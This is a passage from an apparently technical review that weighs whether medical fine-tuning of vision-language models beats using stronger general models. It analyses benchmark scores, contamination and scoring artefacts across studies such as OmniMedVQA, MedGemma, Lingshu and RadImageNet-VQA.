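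Some of the largest recent gains come from training on the same benchmark used for testing. In *UniMedVL*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) used 5.6 million medical examples to build a 14-billion-parameter model that both interprets and generates medical images. Fine-tuning it on individual benchmarks then raised its score from 75.4% to 91.6% on SLAKE and from 61.9% to 67.0% on VQA-RAD.

SLAKE has only 546 images outside its test set. A model that has trained on millions of medical examples is unlikely to learn much about disease from a few hundred more, so most of the 16-point gain probably comes from fitting SLAKE's particular questions and answers. Those questions are also more regular than VQA-RAD's free-form ones, so their style is easier to learn.

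An earlier stage of the same project supports the same conclusion. The general model that Ning and colleagues started from scored 58.9% on SLAKE and 71.1% on OmniMedVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark. After a first round of training on medical image understanding, its SLAKE score fell to 54.8% while its OmniMedVQA score rose to 77.2%. SLAKE scores can therefore fall while a model is gaining medical knowledge. LLaVA-Med's chat score also fell after its caption stage.

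OpenMedReason, a training set of about 450,000 examples, offers a better way to separate the two effects because its developers also tested on unfamiliar benchmarks. About 196,000 of the examples come from figures in biomedical papers, with reasoning based on the text of the paper. The rest come from existing medical datasets, including SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the set and kept the vision encoder unchanged throughout.

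| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | Average of two unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| Existing datasets only | 79.6 | 69.3 | 29.8 |
| Existing datasets and published figures | 80.5 | 70.5 | 32.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 85.1 | 72.5 | 32.5 |

Training on the existing datasets raised the SLAKE score by 17 points, but added less than one point on the unfamiliar benchmarks, MedXpertQA and a set of clinical cases from the journal *JAMA*. Training on the published figures added only one point on SLAKE and 2.5 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Reinforcement learning then added 4.6 points on SLAKE, although only 40 of its 5,120 examples came from SLAKE. In total, the SLAKE score rose by 23 points, compared with only 3.5 on the unfamiliar benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also much harder and demand more clinical reasoning, which may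 explain part of the difference.

Another problem with the VQA-RAD figures is that Baghbanzadeh and colleagues list 3,548 training examples from a dataset with only 3,515 questions in total, and they don't explain the count. The training data may therefore include duplicates, test questions or both.

On open questions, average tokenised F1 rose from 34.2 to 54.7 across the two radiology benchmarks. Surplus words lower F1, so a model can gain a great deal just by learning to reply "CT" instead of a full sentence. The F1 gain therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement is visual. The rise from 43.1% to 65.1% on seven image-classification benchmarks doesn't show this either, because the training data drew on all seven datasets.

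Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also wrote 1,500 test questions, on which the base model scored 47.1% and the trained model 78.5%. When they replaced every image with a blank one, the trained model still scored 58.9%, 12 points more than the base model scored with the images. So at least 12 of the 31 points gained did not require the image. The other 19 may include an improvement in reading images, but measuring it would also require the base model's score on blank images, which the paper doesn't give.

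### Training on one kind of scan at a time

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested how far tuning on one kind of image carries over to others. They trained eight copies of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small general model, each on a different kind of image from OmniMedVQA. They then tested every copy on held-out questions about all eight kinds.

They used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization. The model writes four answers to each question, and a program gives each one a reward r, mainly for choosing the right letter. Each answer's advantage, which decides how far training favours it, is its reward compared with the group's:

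advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is right, it gets an advantage of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

The table shows part of the resulting grid, with the score on the trained kind in bold. Dermoscopy images are magnified photographs of skin.

| Trained on | Tested on CT | MRI | X-ray | Ultrasound |
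|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 45.1 | 38.6 | 39.3 | 30.9 |
| CT | **98.3** | 74.4 | 80.6 | 51.9 |
| MRI | 62.3 | **99.3** | 73.8 | 53.2 |
| X-ray | 79.7 | 68.3 | **95.9** | 49.3 |
| Ultrasound | 55.9 | 64.0 | 70.5 | **99.9** |
| Dermoscopy | 53.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 | 49.8 |

Across the full grid, every copy scored above 92% on its own kind of image. On the others, scores ranged from 49% to 81% and averaged 66.1%. Tuning on one kind of scan is therefore a poor substitute for tuning on another, as CheXagent's scores outside chest X-rays also suggested. Lai and colleagues don't say whether they kept slices from the same patient together when they divided the data, so the scores above 92% may be somewhat inflated.

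Lai and colleagues emphasise how well the training generalises, reporting an overall average of 69.9%, compared with 68.1% for Qwen2-VL-72B, a general model 36 times larger. But their average includes the eight cases in which a copy of the model was tested on the kind of image it had trained on. Without those, it falls to 66.1%, below the larger model. A version that answers without writing out its reasoning averages 68.8% on unfamiliar kinds of image, roughly level with the larger model.

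The gains on unfamiliar images are large compared with the base model, but it is unclear where they come from. Training on skin photographs raised accuracy on X-rays from 39% to 73%, although such photographs don't show what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. The tuned model probably learned how to handle multiple-choice questions. Lai and colleagues print one question where this could help. It asks which abnormality is present in an abdominal CT and offers pneumonia, sinusitis, urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract) and osteoporosis. A model that recognises an abdomen can choose urolithiasis by elimination, without finding the stone.

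A second experiment varied the question type and kept every image type. It comes closest to separating answer style from subject knowledge.

| Training | Modality | Anatomy | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 30.7 | 36.5 |
| On one other type of question | 97.3–98.6 | 52.3–56.6 | 55.4–59.9 |
| On the same type of question | 99.5 | 96.1 | 98.3 |

Training on any other type of question was enough for the model to answer modality questions well. The base model could evidently already distinguish the kinds of scan but often failed to choose the right answer letter. Training on modality questions alone also raised disease accuracy from 36.5% to 55.4%, but disease accuracy reached 98% only with training on disease questions.

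This result partly supports the builders' argument, because disease and anatomy required specific examples but modality did not. However, the last 40 points or so could still come partly from patterns that hold only in OmniMedVQA, such as which diagnosis is usually correct for images from a particular source. Ruling that out would require a test on disease images from elsewhere.

### Tests on which answer style helps less

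Google's team asked MedGemma 1.5 yes/no questions about specific conditions in whole CT and MRI volumes, such as "suspicious lung nodules" or a torn meniscus in the knee. They balanced positive and negative cases, so chance level is 50%. The two versions of MedGemma and two general models of similar size scored as follows:

| Test | Qwen3-VL 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
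| Conditions on CT (accuracy) | 52.8 | 54.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| Conditions on MRI (accuracy) | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 64.7 |
| Locating regions on chest X-rays (overlap) | 8.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 38.0 |
| SLAKE (tokenised F1) | 53.5 | not given | 72.3 | 59.8 |
| VQA-RAD (tokenised F1) | 46.9 | not given | 49.9 | 48.1 |

The general models are close to guessing on both kinds of volume, and MedGemma 1.5 is clearly better. A tendency to favor yes or no answers can't produce that gain. But the prompt also included the patient's history, and the training scans came from the same network of American clinics as the test scans, so MedGemma 1.5 may have learned which histories go with which conditions. Its scores are also still low, at only 11 points above chance after training on 283,000 CT examples.

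The SLAKE score, by contrast, fell by 12.5 points between the two versions. The developers call this a minor regression and point out that the score depends on word overlap with unstandardised answers. But they scored both versions this way, so word overlap explains the fall only if the new version words its answers differently. They had also changed the prompts. The first MedGemma had used SLAKE's training images at three stages, so familiarity may account for some of its original lead. Whatever the cause, the version that is better at detecting disease in CT and MRI volumes scores worse on SLAKE, so a SLAKE gain is poor evidence that a model has learned to detect disease.

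The largest change is in locating parts of the chest. The score is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. MedGemma 1.5, which had trained on about 40,000 X-rays with boxes, raised the score from 3.1% to 38.0%. The earlier version had trained on 231,000 chest X-rays with written reports and scored below its base model, so reports alone did not teach it to draw boxes. Part of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format, which is four coordinates in a particular order. Lungs and hearts also occupy roughly the same place in most frontal X-rays, so a model could do fairly well by learning their average positions. Those averages would be little help in finding a small lesion, which could be anywhere.

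The best evidence for medical tuning comes from chest X-ray collections that MedGemma's developers did not use in training. On CheXpert, MedGemma 1.5 averages an F1 of 48.2 across five conditions, against 33.5 for Qwen3-VL 4B. On ChestX-ray14, it averages 48.4 across three conditions, against 34.6. F1 here measures how well a model finds true cases while avoiding false alarms, so long answers don't lower it as they do on SLAKE. However, it depends on how readily a model answers yes, and the developers tuned the prompts by hand for MedGemma. Version 1.5's further training added little here, since the first MedGemma had already scored 48.1 on CheXpert and 50.1 on ChestX-ray14. *Lost in the Hype* (2026), an outside study of performance losses among medical models in image classification, describes version 1.5's gains over the first version on standard two-dimensional images as modest.

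## The case that strong general models transfer without medical tuning

People who hold the second view argue that the strength of the general model matters more than medical tuning. Medical tuning starts from a general model, and developers keep releasing stronger ones, so a team that spends a year collecting scans may finish with a medical model that a newer general model already beats. Answering a question about a scan requires understanding the question, recalling some medicine, relating it to the image and replying in the required form. Larger and newer general models do most of this better whatever the subject, and their training data include plenty of medical text.

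### An early sign in OmniMedVQA

Hu, Li and colleagues reported in *OmniMedVQA* (2024) that a general model came first on their new medical benchmark. They turned the existing labels in 73 public collections of medical images into 127,995 questions about 118,010 images. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions and wrote one to three wrong options for each.

The study tested eight general models and four medically tuned ones, and scored each in two ways. In the first, the model writes a reply and a program picks the option with the most similar wording. In the second, the program picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The study added the second method because some models, especially the medical ones, often did not choose any of the options.

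| Model | Modality | Organ or body part | Disease | All questions | All questions, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random guessing* | 25.0 | 25.8 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| **General** | | | | | |
| BLIP-2 | 57.5 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 33.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 70.6 | 42.8 | 33.6 | 42.5 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA | 27.2 | 26.0 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 20.0 |
| **Medically tuned** | | | | | |
| MedVInT | 59.8 | 41.4 | 36.8 | 41.5 | 25.8 |
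| Med-Flamingo | 28.7 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 36.2 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-Med | 31.4 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| RadFM | 21.3 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 26.8 | 29.0 |

BLIP-2 beat the best medical model by 9 points, and Hu and colleagues concluded that medical models do worse than general ones. This holds only at the top of the ranking. The eight general models average 33.8% and the four medical ones 33.3%, and MedVInT and Med-Flamingo each beat six of the eight general models. The conclusion therefore depends on BLIP-2 and its extension, InstructBLIP.

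BLIP-2's lead also depends on the scoring rule. Its accuracy on disease questions, which make up 57% of the benchmark, drops from 46% to 23% under the probability rule. Under that rule, all twelve models score between 19% and 29% on these questions, while guessing would score 28%. The rule tends to favour options with short or common wording, so the low score doesn't prove that BLIP-2 had no knowledge of disease. But because its accuracy halves when only the scoring changes, the 46% is weak evidence of medical skill.

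MiniGPT-4 is another reason for caution. It uses the same vision encoder as BLIP-2 with a different language model, but it scored only 30.5% under the first rule. BLIP-2's 20-point advantage must therefore come from the connecting layer or the language model.

As builders of medical models would expect, these models did relatively well on the images that look least like everyday photographs. MedVInT was the best of the twelve models on MRI, though only by one point, and RadFM was the best on CT and X-ray under the probability rule.

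### Size against medical tuning

A year later, *How Far Have Medical Vision-Language Models Come?* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested much stronger models on seven benchmarks. The models included four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and two sizes of Lingshu, a medically tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL. HuatuoGPT-Vision is another medically tuned family.

| Model | SLAKE | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA |
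|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.7 | 54.6 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.7 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 73.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 78.0 | 68.4 | 66.6 |
| **Medically tuned** | | | |
| Lingshu-7B | 80.3 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| Lingshu-32B | 77.2 | 63.0 | 76.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 76.4 | 60.6 | 74.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-32B | 77.6 | 68.9 | 76.2 |

On SLAKE, Qwen gains 19 points from size alone. Other factors also help, since MiMo-VL-7B, another general model, scores about 12 points higher than the Qwen model of the same size. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen trails Lingshu-7B, which is a tenth as large. Part of Lingshu's lead may come from familiarity with SLAKE's style of question, which greatly raised the scores of OpenMedReason's models.

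Qwen2.5-VL-32B has the highest VQA-RAD score of the ten models tested, but it leads the larger HuatuoGPT-Vision by only about four questions. Most of the VQA-RAD scores correspond to whole numbers of right answers out of 251, the number of closed questions in the usual test set. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

Liu and colleagues conclude that large general models already match or surpass medical ones on several benchmarks. In their table, a general model comes first on two of the seven benchmarks: VQA-RAD and the medical part of MMMU, a collection of university-level exam questions. Medical models lead on the other five. On OmniMedVQA, where BLIP-2 had beaten every medical model in 2024, three of the four medical models now beat the largest Qwen model by at least 7 points.

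Medical tuning improved the smaller Qwen model more than the larger one. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, Lingshu-7B, the medically tuned version, scores 8.1 points more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The untuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen scores 8.5 points more than the 7-billion one, so tuning helped the smaller model about as much as a fourfold increase in size. At 32 billion parameters, tuning adds only 2.1 points on average and lowers the VQA-RAD score by about 7. These results cover only two sizes of one model family, so they are weak evidence that tuning generally helps stronger models less.

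### Fine-tuning a general model for one task

Some researchers make the more modest claim that a general model needs only a little training on the task at hand. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, compared general and medical models before and after such training.

One of the methods was low-rank adaptation, which keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of eight, training adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

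The first version of the study gives these scores for LLaVA and LLaVA-Med. The closed columns show accuracy, and the open columns show marks out of 100 given by GPT-4.

| Model | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.8 | 52.6 | 56.2 | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-Med | 49.6 | 62.2 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA after low-rank adaptation | 54.4 | 67.3 | 84.3 | 87.0 |
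| LLaVA-Med after low-rank adaptation | 57.3 | 74.9 | 84.8 | 86.5 |

On SLAKE, LLaVA was ahead before fine-tuning, but afterward the two models were nearly level, with a difference of two correct answers on the 416 closed questions. On VQA-RAD, LLaVA-Med kept its lead after fine-tuning, answering 188 of the 251 closed questions correctly to LLaVA's 169. Medical training had evidently given LLaVA-Med something that LLaVA did not gain from a short period of training on VQA-RAD.

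LLaVA's 23-point rise on SLAKE's closed questions came after training on other SLAKE questions, so much of it may reflect familiarity with the benchmark. Fine-tuning on thousands of radiology questions is also medical tuning on a small scale, so the result doesn't show that a general model can do without it. At most, it shows that a hospital with its own labelled data might not need a model already trained on millions of medical images.

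The latest version of the study introduces MedVLMBench, which covers 18 models and 12 public datasets. For question answering, Zhong and colleagues pooled the results of the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families. Before any fine-tuning, medical models scored about 7 points higher than general ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 12 points. Fine-tuned general models beat medical models without fine-tuning by about 9 points, but this comparison favors the general models because only they were trained on the task. In the Gemma family, fine-tuned general models scored about the same as MedGemma without fine-tuning.

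General models led medical models by about 6 points (interval 0 to 11) when both had the same fine-tuning on kinds of image that were new to the medical models. The pooled results include no equal comparison on familiar kinds of image, where medical training should help most. The LLaVA scores above are the best evidence for those images, and they show one tie and one clear lead for the medical model.

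MedVLMBench also tests disease detection directly, using models like CLIP that score how well an image matches a phrase. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, general models averaged an AUROC of 50.4%. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so random guessing scores 50%. Fine-tuning raised the average to 84.5%. The general encoders therefore contained much information about chest disease, but the models could not use it until they were trained on labelled X-rays. CheXpert's training set has 223,414 images, far more labelled images than most hospitals have.

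### Exam questions with written cases

The largest leads for general models come from medical exams. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 models on 1,534 five-option questions with images from the Korean medical licensing exams of 2012 to 2023. The best open model was Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It scored 83.7%, while the best medically tuned model, Lingshu-32B, scored 66.1%.

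In one question, a 67-year-old man has had a sudden, severe headache for six hours, with a stiff neck and vomiting. The question shows his brain CT and asks which of five kinds of bleeding he has. These are textbook symptoms of subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding into the space around the brain, so a model with enough medical knowledge could make a good guess without the scan. It would have much less information to guess from if the question were only "Is there bleeding, and where?"

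Choi and colleagues also tested the models on text-only questions from the same exams, which helps to separate knowledge from sight:

| Exam questions | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | Lingshu-32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, text only | 84.2 | 63.0 | 21.2 |
| 2022, with images | 79.7 | 62.6 | 17.1 |
| 2023, text only | 88.0 | 64.4 | 23.6 |
| 2023, with images | 84.9 | 71.3 | 13.6 |

The general model's lead is larger on questions without an image, so most of it probably comes from medical knowledge, reasoning and a better command of Korean. The exam papers are public, so any of the models may have trained on them, which could also contribute to the lead.

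In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) used image questions from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists, and ran models without the image, the question text, or both. The text helped the models more than the image did, and the models were less accurate on questions that depend mainly on the image. A high exam score is therefore good evidence that a model knows medicine, but much weaker evidence that it can read a scan.

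### Trick questions

Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, tested whether models notice when something is wrong with a question. Their benchmark, Multi-Med, has 1,000 questions about CT, MRI, chest X-rays, heart tracings and tissue slides, divided equally into four types. Ordinary questions test standard image understanding. Mismatch questions come with the wrong kind of image, such as an X-ray with a question about an MRI. False-premise questions assume something the image does not support, and false-suggestion questions state an incorrect clinical claim.

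| Model | Ordinary | Mismatch | False premise | False suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 24.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 38.0 | 72.9 |
| **Medically tuned** | | | | | |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
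| MedGemma-4B | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |

Qwen3-VL-8B came first of the ten models, ahead of GPT-4o at 70.2%. It almost always detected when an image was the wrong kind, which fits the view that strong general models can recognise scans. But it resisted only 38% of false suggestions, which matters if a doctor's question contains a mistaken diagnosis.

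Comparing models of the same size, Cao and Peng call the apparent progress from medical fine-tuning partly an illusion, but their figures don't support such a broad conclusion. Qwen3-VL-4B leads MedGemma-4B by 37.2 points overall but by only 13.6 on ordinary questions. Ordinary questions make up a quarter of the overall score, so they contribute 3.4 points to the gap, and the trick questions contribute the other 33.8.

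MedGemma-4B's trouble with trick questions may not come from medical tuning either. Qwen2-VL-2B, an older general model, has the same score on ordinary questions and does worse on two of the three trick types. Multi-Med does not include Gemma 3, so its results can't show whether medical tuning made MedGemma worse at rejecting false premises or whether it was never good at it.

LLaVA-Med scored zero on 250 false-premise questions, although they come with answer choices and random guessing would get some of them right. The model may accept every premise, or it may fail to choose an option in a form the scoring program can read. The second explanation would also help explain why it scores 20 points below LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary questions. Cao and Peng don't describe how they matched replies to options.

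Medical models are known to produce replies that can't be parsed. *MILM* (2026), a study of hospital measurements over time, found this problem in a large share of MedGemma-4B's replies but not in those of the general model Qwen3-4B. MedGemma-4B scored lower than Qwen3-4B in all eight comparisons. The task involved no images, so it did not test how well MedGemma reads scans, but it shows that a model can score badly because of the form of its replies.

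Cao and Peng also report that the differences between their four best models, which include MedGemma-27B, are not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that MedGemma-27B performs as well as the other three. They divided the benchmark into 20 small tasks, ranked the ten models on each, and compared average ranks. With this design, two models' average ranks must differ by about three places to be significant at the 5% level. The test also does not account for the size of the differences in scores. The 15.8-point gap between Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-27B on 1,000 questions is much too large to be sampling error.

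### Newer base models and the value of tuning

Most of these comparisons give the general model an unfair advantage. A contest between Lingshu and Qwen3-VL, for example, combines the effect of medical tuning with that of a newer base. Choi and colleagues tested enough models to separate the two. On the Korean exam, the gap of 17.6 points between Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Lingshu-32B breaks down as follows:

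| Step | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| From Qwen2.5-VL-32B (63.0) to Qwen3-VL-32B (76.5) | +13.5 |
| From Qwen3-VL-32B to its Thinking version (83.7) | +7.2 |
| From Qwen2.5-VL-32B to Lingshu-32B (66.1) | +3.1 |

The first two steps add 20.7 points to the general model, and the third adds 3.1 to the medical one. A newer base model and explicit reasoning therefore helped much more than medical tuning. MedGemma's results vary with the training recipe. On the same exam, the first 4-billion-parameter version scored the same as Gemma 3, and version 1.5 scored 10 points higher.

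A newer general model can still lose to a medical model with an older base. *Mr3D-VL* (2026) compared the newer Qwen3.5 models with Lingshu and Hulu-Med, another medically tuned model, on three-dimensional MRI scans. The Qwen3.5 models, including one with only 4 billion parameters, wrote better reports by several measures, but both medical models beat them on every measure for open-ended questions.

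Stronger models may also score higher partly because they are better at giving answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared models' written answers with the predictions of a simple classifier. They trained the classifier on up to 1,000 labelled examples to predict the right option from the numbers a model computes internally after reading the image and question. With written answers, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 beat the 4-billion version by 14 points on SLAKE and 17 on VQA-RAD. With the classifier, its lead shrank to 3 and 4 points. The classifier can also learn which answers are common in a benchmark, which would narrow the gap between the two models, so the effect of answering skill is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

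The evidence supports only a narrower version of this view. On tests that reward knowledge and reasoning, switching to a newer or larger general model can improve scores more than medical tuning does, and such a model can beat a medical model built on an older base. This matters to a hospital choosing between existing models, even if the comparison is unfair to medical tuning. Tuning can still help. Lingshu-7B is well ahead of its own base on SLAKE, and LLaVA-Med kept its lead on VQA-RAD after it and the model it was compared with had the same fine-tuning.

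The evidence is weakest on disease and position. Of the question-answering studies described here, only OmniMedVQA reports accuracy on disease questions separately, and the models it tested are from 2023. In the other studies, a general model could raise its score by naming more organs or recalling more medical facts without getting better at finding lesions. Google's yes/no questions about whole CT volumes come closer to testing that skill, and Qwen3-VL 4B barely beat guessing on them.

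## How newer open models do on each type of question

In 2024, Yan and colleagues reported that strong models were near perfect on ProbMed's questions about the kind of scan but poor on those about condition and position. Those models are now old, and newer open ones such as Qwen3-VL and MedGemma appear to have no published ProbMed scores. Three later benchmarks divide their questions in a similar way. None uses ProbMed's paired scoring, so their percentages are not comparable with the 2024 ones, but they do show whether a model still does much better on some categories than on others.

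### Body region and disease on the same slices

*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. It contains 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI slices from RadImageNet, a collection in which experts labelled each image with a body region and a pathology. The questions were generated from those labels and cover eight body regions, 97 pathologies, and whether the slice shows anything abnormal.

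Region and pathology questions come in the same four forms: free text, yes/no with the answer yes, yes/no with the answer no, and multiple choice. For pathology, the wrong options are other diseases of the same region, plus "no pathology seen", so recognising the region does not help a model choose among them. A language model judged the free-text replies and agreed with human reviewers on 90.6% of a sample of 380.

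These are the zero-shot scores of the ten open models. "Yes" and "No" are the correct answers to the yes/no questions.

| Model | Choice: region | Choice: pathology | Free text: region | Free text: pathology | Region: Yes | Region: No | Pathology: Yes | Pathology: No | Abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random guessing* | 25 | 25 | near 0 | near 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **General** | | | | | | | | | |
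| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 88.7 | 33.6 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 55.3 | 61.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 77.9 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 10.0 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 21.4 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.5 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 9.8 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 69.2 | 47.4 | 69.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.3 | 41.8 | 50.9 | 9.9 | 98.1 | 75.9 | 85.9 | 27.8 | 58.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.9 | 47.1 | 56.6 | 11.7 | 98.2 | 74.4 | 86.7 | 33.7 | 74.4 |
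| **Medically tuned** | | | | | | | | | |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 58.1 | 26.4 | 44.3 | 10.2 | 89.9 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 22.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 88.3 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 13.6 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 60.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 84.8 | 36.8 | 62.9 | 30.6 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 54.2 | 77.4 | 55.4 |
| Lingshu-7B | 88.9 | 29.6 | 49.6 | 15.7 | 90.7 | 85.1 | 57.0 | 78.8 | 47.9 |
| Lingshu-32B | 89.3 | 31.7 | 45.2 | 14.4 | 75.5 | 92.1 | 46.4 | 88.8 | 54.5 |

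InternVL3.5-14B chose the correct region 89.9% of the time and the correct pathology 47.1% of the time, on the same slices, in the same format and with the same chance level. All ten models scored more than 30 points higher on region than on pathology. They therefore still follow the general pattern of 2024, recognising the body part they are shown much better than what is wrong with it.

Some of this gap comes from the labels. Each image has only one pathology label, although a patient can have several findings, so a model that names a different but real finding gets no credit. The labels also separate "soft tissue edema" from "soft tissue fluid", which would be hard to tell apart on a single slice. Similarly, some models lost points on free-text region questions because they were shown an abdomen and named one prominent organ, such as the bladder.

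The yes/no columns are easiest to interpret in pairs, because a model that ignores the image averages 50% across each pair, however often it says yes. On pathology, InternVL3.5-14B scored 86.7% when the answer was yes and 33.7% when it was no, averaging 60.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 49.8%, no better than chance. The medically tuned models other than LLaVA-Med averaged between 65.8% and 67.9%, above every general model in the table.

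General models lead on closed pathology questions only when the answer is yes, although Butsanets and colleagues draw this conclusion without that limit. They also report that InternVL3.5-14B, a general model, has the highest overall average, at 63.6%, compared with 51.5% for MedGemma and 48.9% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. But the scores in those last two models' columns average 62.3% and 62.1%, so InternVL3.5-14B leads by only about one point.

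### Abnormality scores and constant answers

On the abnormality questions, none of the ten models clearly beats the score it would get by calling every slice abnormal. That baseline is 71.9%, the share of the 1,000 slices that are abnormal. The best score, 74.4%, is only 2.5 points higher, within the margin of error of about 3 points, and Qwen2.5-VL's scores of about 70% are slightly below the baseline. The models may not have given the same answer every time, but these scores give little reason to think that any of them can separate normal slices from abnormal ones.

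GPT-5 scored 27.5%, close to the 28.1% that a model would get by always answering "normal". Butsanets and colleagues suspect that safety training makes such models reluctant to report an abnormality. This could explain GPT-5's score, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (17.8%) and LLaVA-Med (22.4%), which are well below 28.1%. Some of their replies probably lacked the word that the scoring program was looking for.

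The medical models' bias also changes with the format. In yes/no questions, they rejected most false pathologies. In multiple-choice questions, their accuracy fell as the researchers included "no pathology seen" among the options more often. Butsanets and colleagues take this drop as a sign that medical models tend to assume a disease is present. General models changed much less. Neither group is simply overcautious or too ready to find disease.

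### What fine-tuning added

Without the images, the models Butsanets and colleagues tested on RadImageNet-VQA scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions, which is chance level, and 2–10% on free-text ones. Scores well above chance on this benchmark therefore depend on the image. With the images, most models scored 10–16% on free-text pathology questions, not far above the 2–10% text-only range, though that range also includes the easier region questions. On VQA-RAD and SLAKE, text-only scores ranged from 11.5% to 33%.

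The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Lingshu-7B on a collection that combined RadImageNet-VQA's training part (750,000 images) with several other radiology datasets. Average accuracy rose by 19.5 to 22.5 points:

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Region, multiple choice | 80.5–88.9 | 98.5–99.4 |
| Abnormal or not | 47.9–69.5 | 85.9–87.7 |

The gain on abnormality questions matters more, because always giving the same answer would score well below 86%. Pathology also improved but remained the weakest task. The test slices come from the same collection as the training slices, and the questions use the same templates, so accuracy on another hospital's scans could be lower.

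Lingshu-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its base model, ended up with nearly the same accuracy. Butsanets and colleagues infer that accuracy depends mainly on training on radiology questions, and that earlier medical training adds little. However, this much new training data could erase any advantage from the earlier training, which might still help a hospital with only a few thousand labelled scans.

The researchers also tested LLaVA-OneVision with both its usual SigLIP encoder and MedSigLIP, the medical version that Google trained for MedGemma. The model did better with SigLIP. This is weaker evidence against medical encoders than it seems, because the researchers trained both encoders further on radiology images before the test, and most of MedSigLIP's medical training had used microscope images of tissue, not CT or MRI.

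### From the kind of scan to the diagnosis

*DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) arranges its questions in the order in which a doctor might work through an image. The main part has 4,480 multiple-choice questions about CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-rays and tissue slides. Physicians wrote them, and a senior clinician reviewed each one. The two open models below are similar in size but have different base models.

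| Level | Random guessing | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (general) | HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B (medically tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 49 | 61 | 61 |
| Basic information (kind of scan, body part, view) | 29 | 73 | 85 |
| Organs and tissues | 27 | 51 | 58 |
| Lesions | 25 | 48 | 54 |
| Diagnosis | 24 | 56 | 59 |

The paper's text describes these as CT results, but they probably cover all five kinds of image. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 54% on diagnosis in the same table, while the text gives its score for CT as 71%.

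Basic information is clearly the easiest level, even though it includes harder details than the kind of scan, such as the magnification of a tissue slide. Zhou and colleagues don't separate modality from body part in these scores, so the 73% and 85% probably understate how well the models recognise the kind of scan. Other evidence suggests that strong open models rarely misidentify it. In Cao and Peng's test, Qwen3-VL-8B detected almost every image of the wrong kind, and Lai and colleagues' small Qwen2-VL model answered at least 97% of modality questions correctly once it had learned the answer format.

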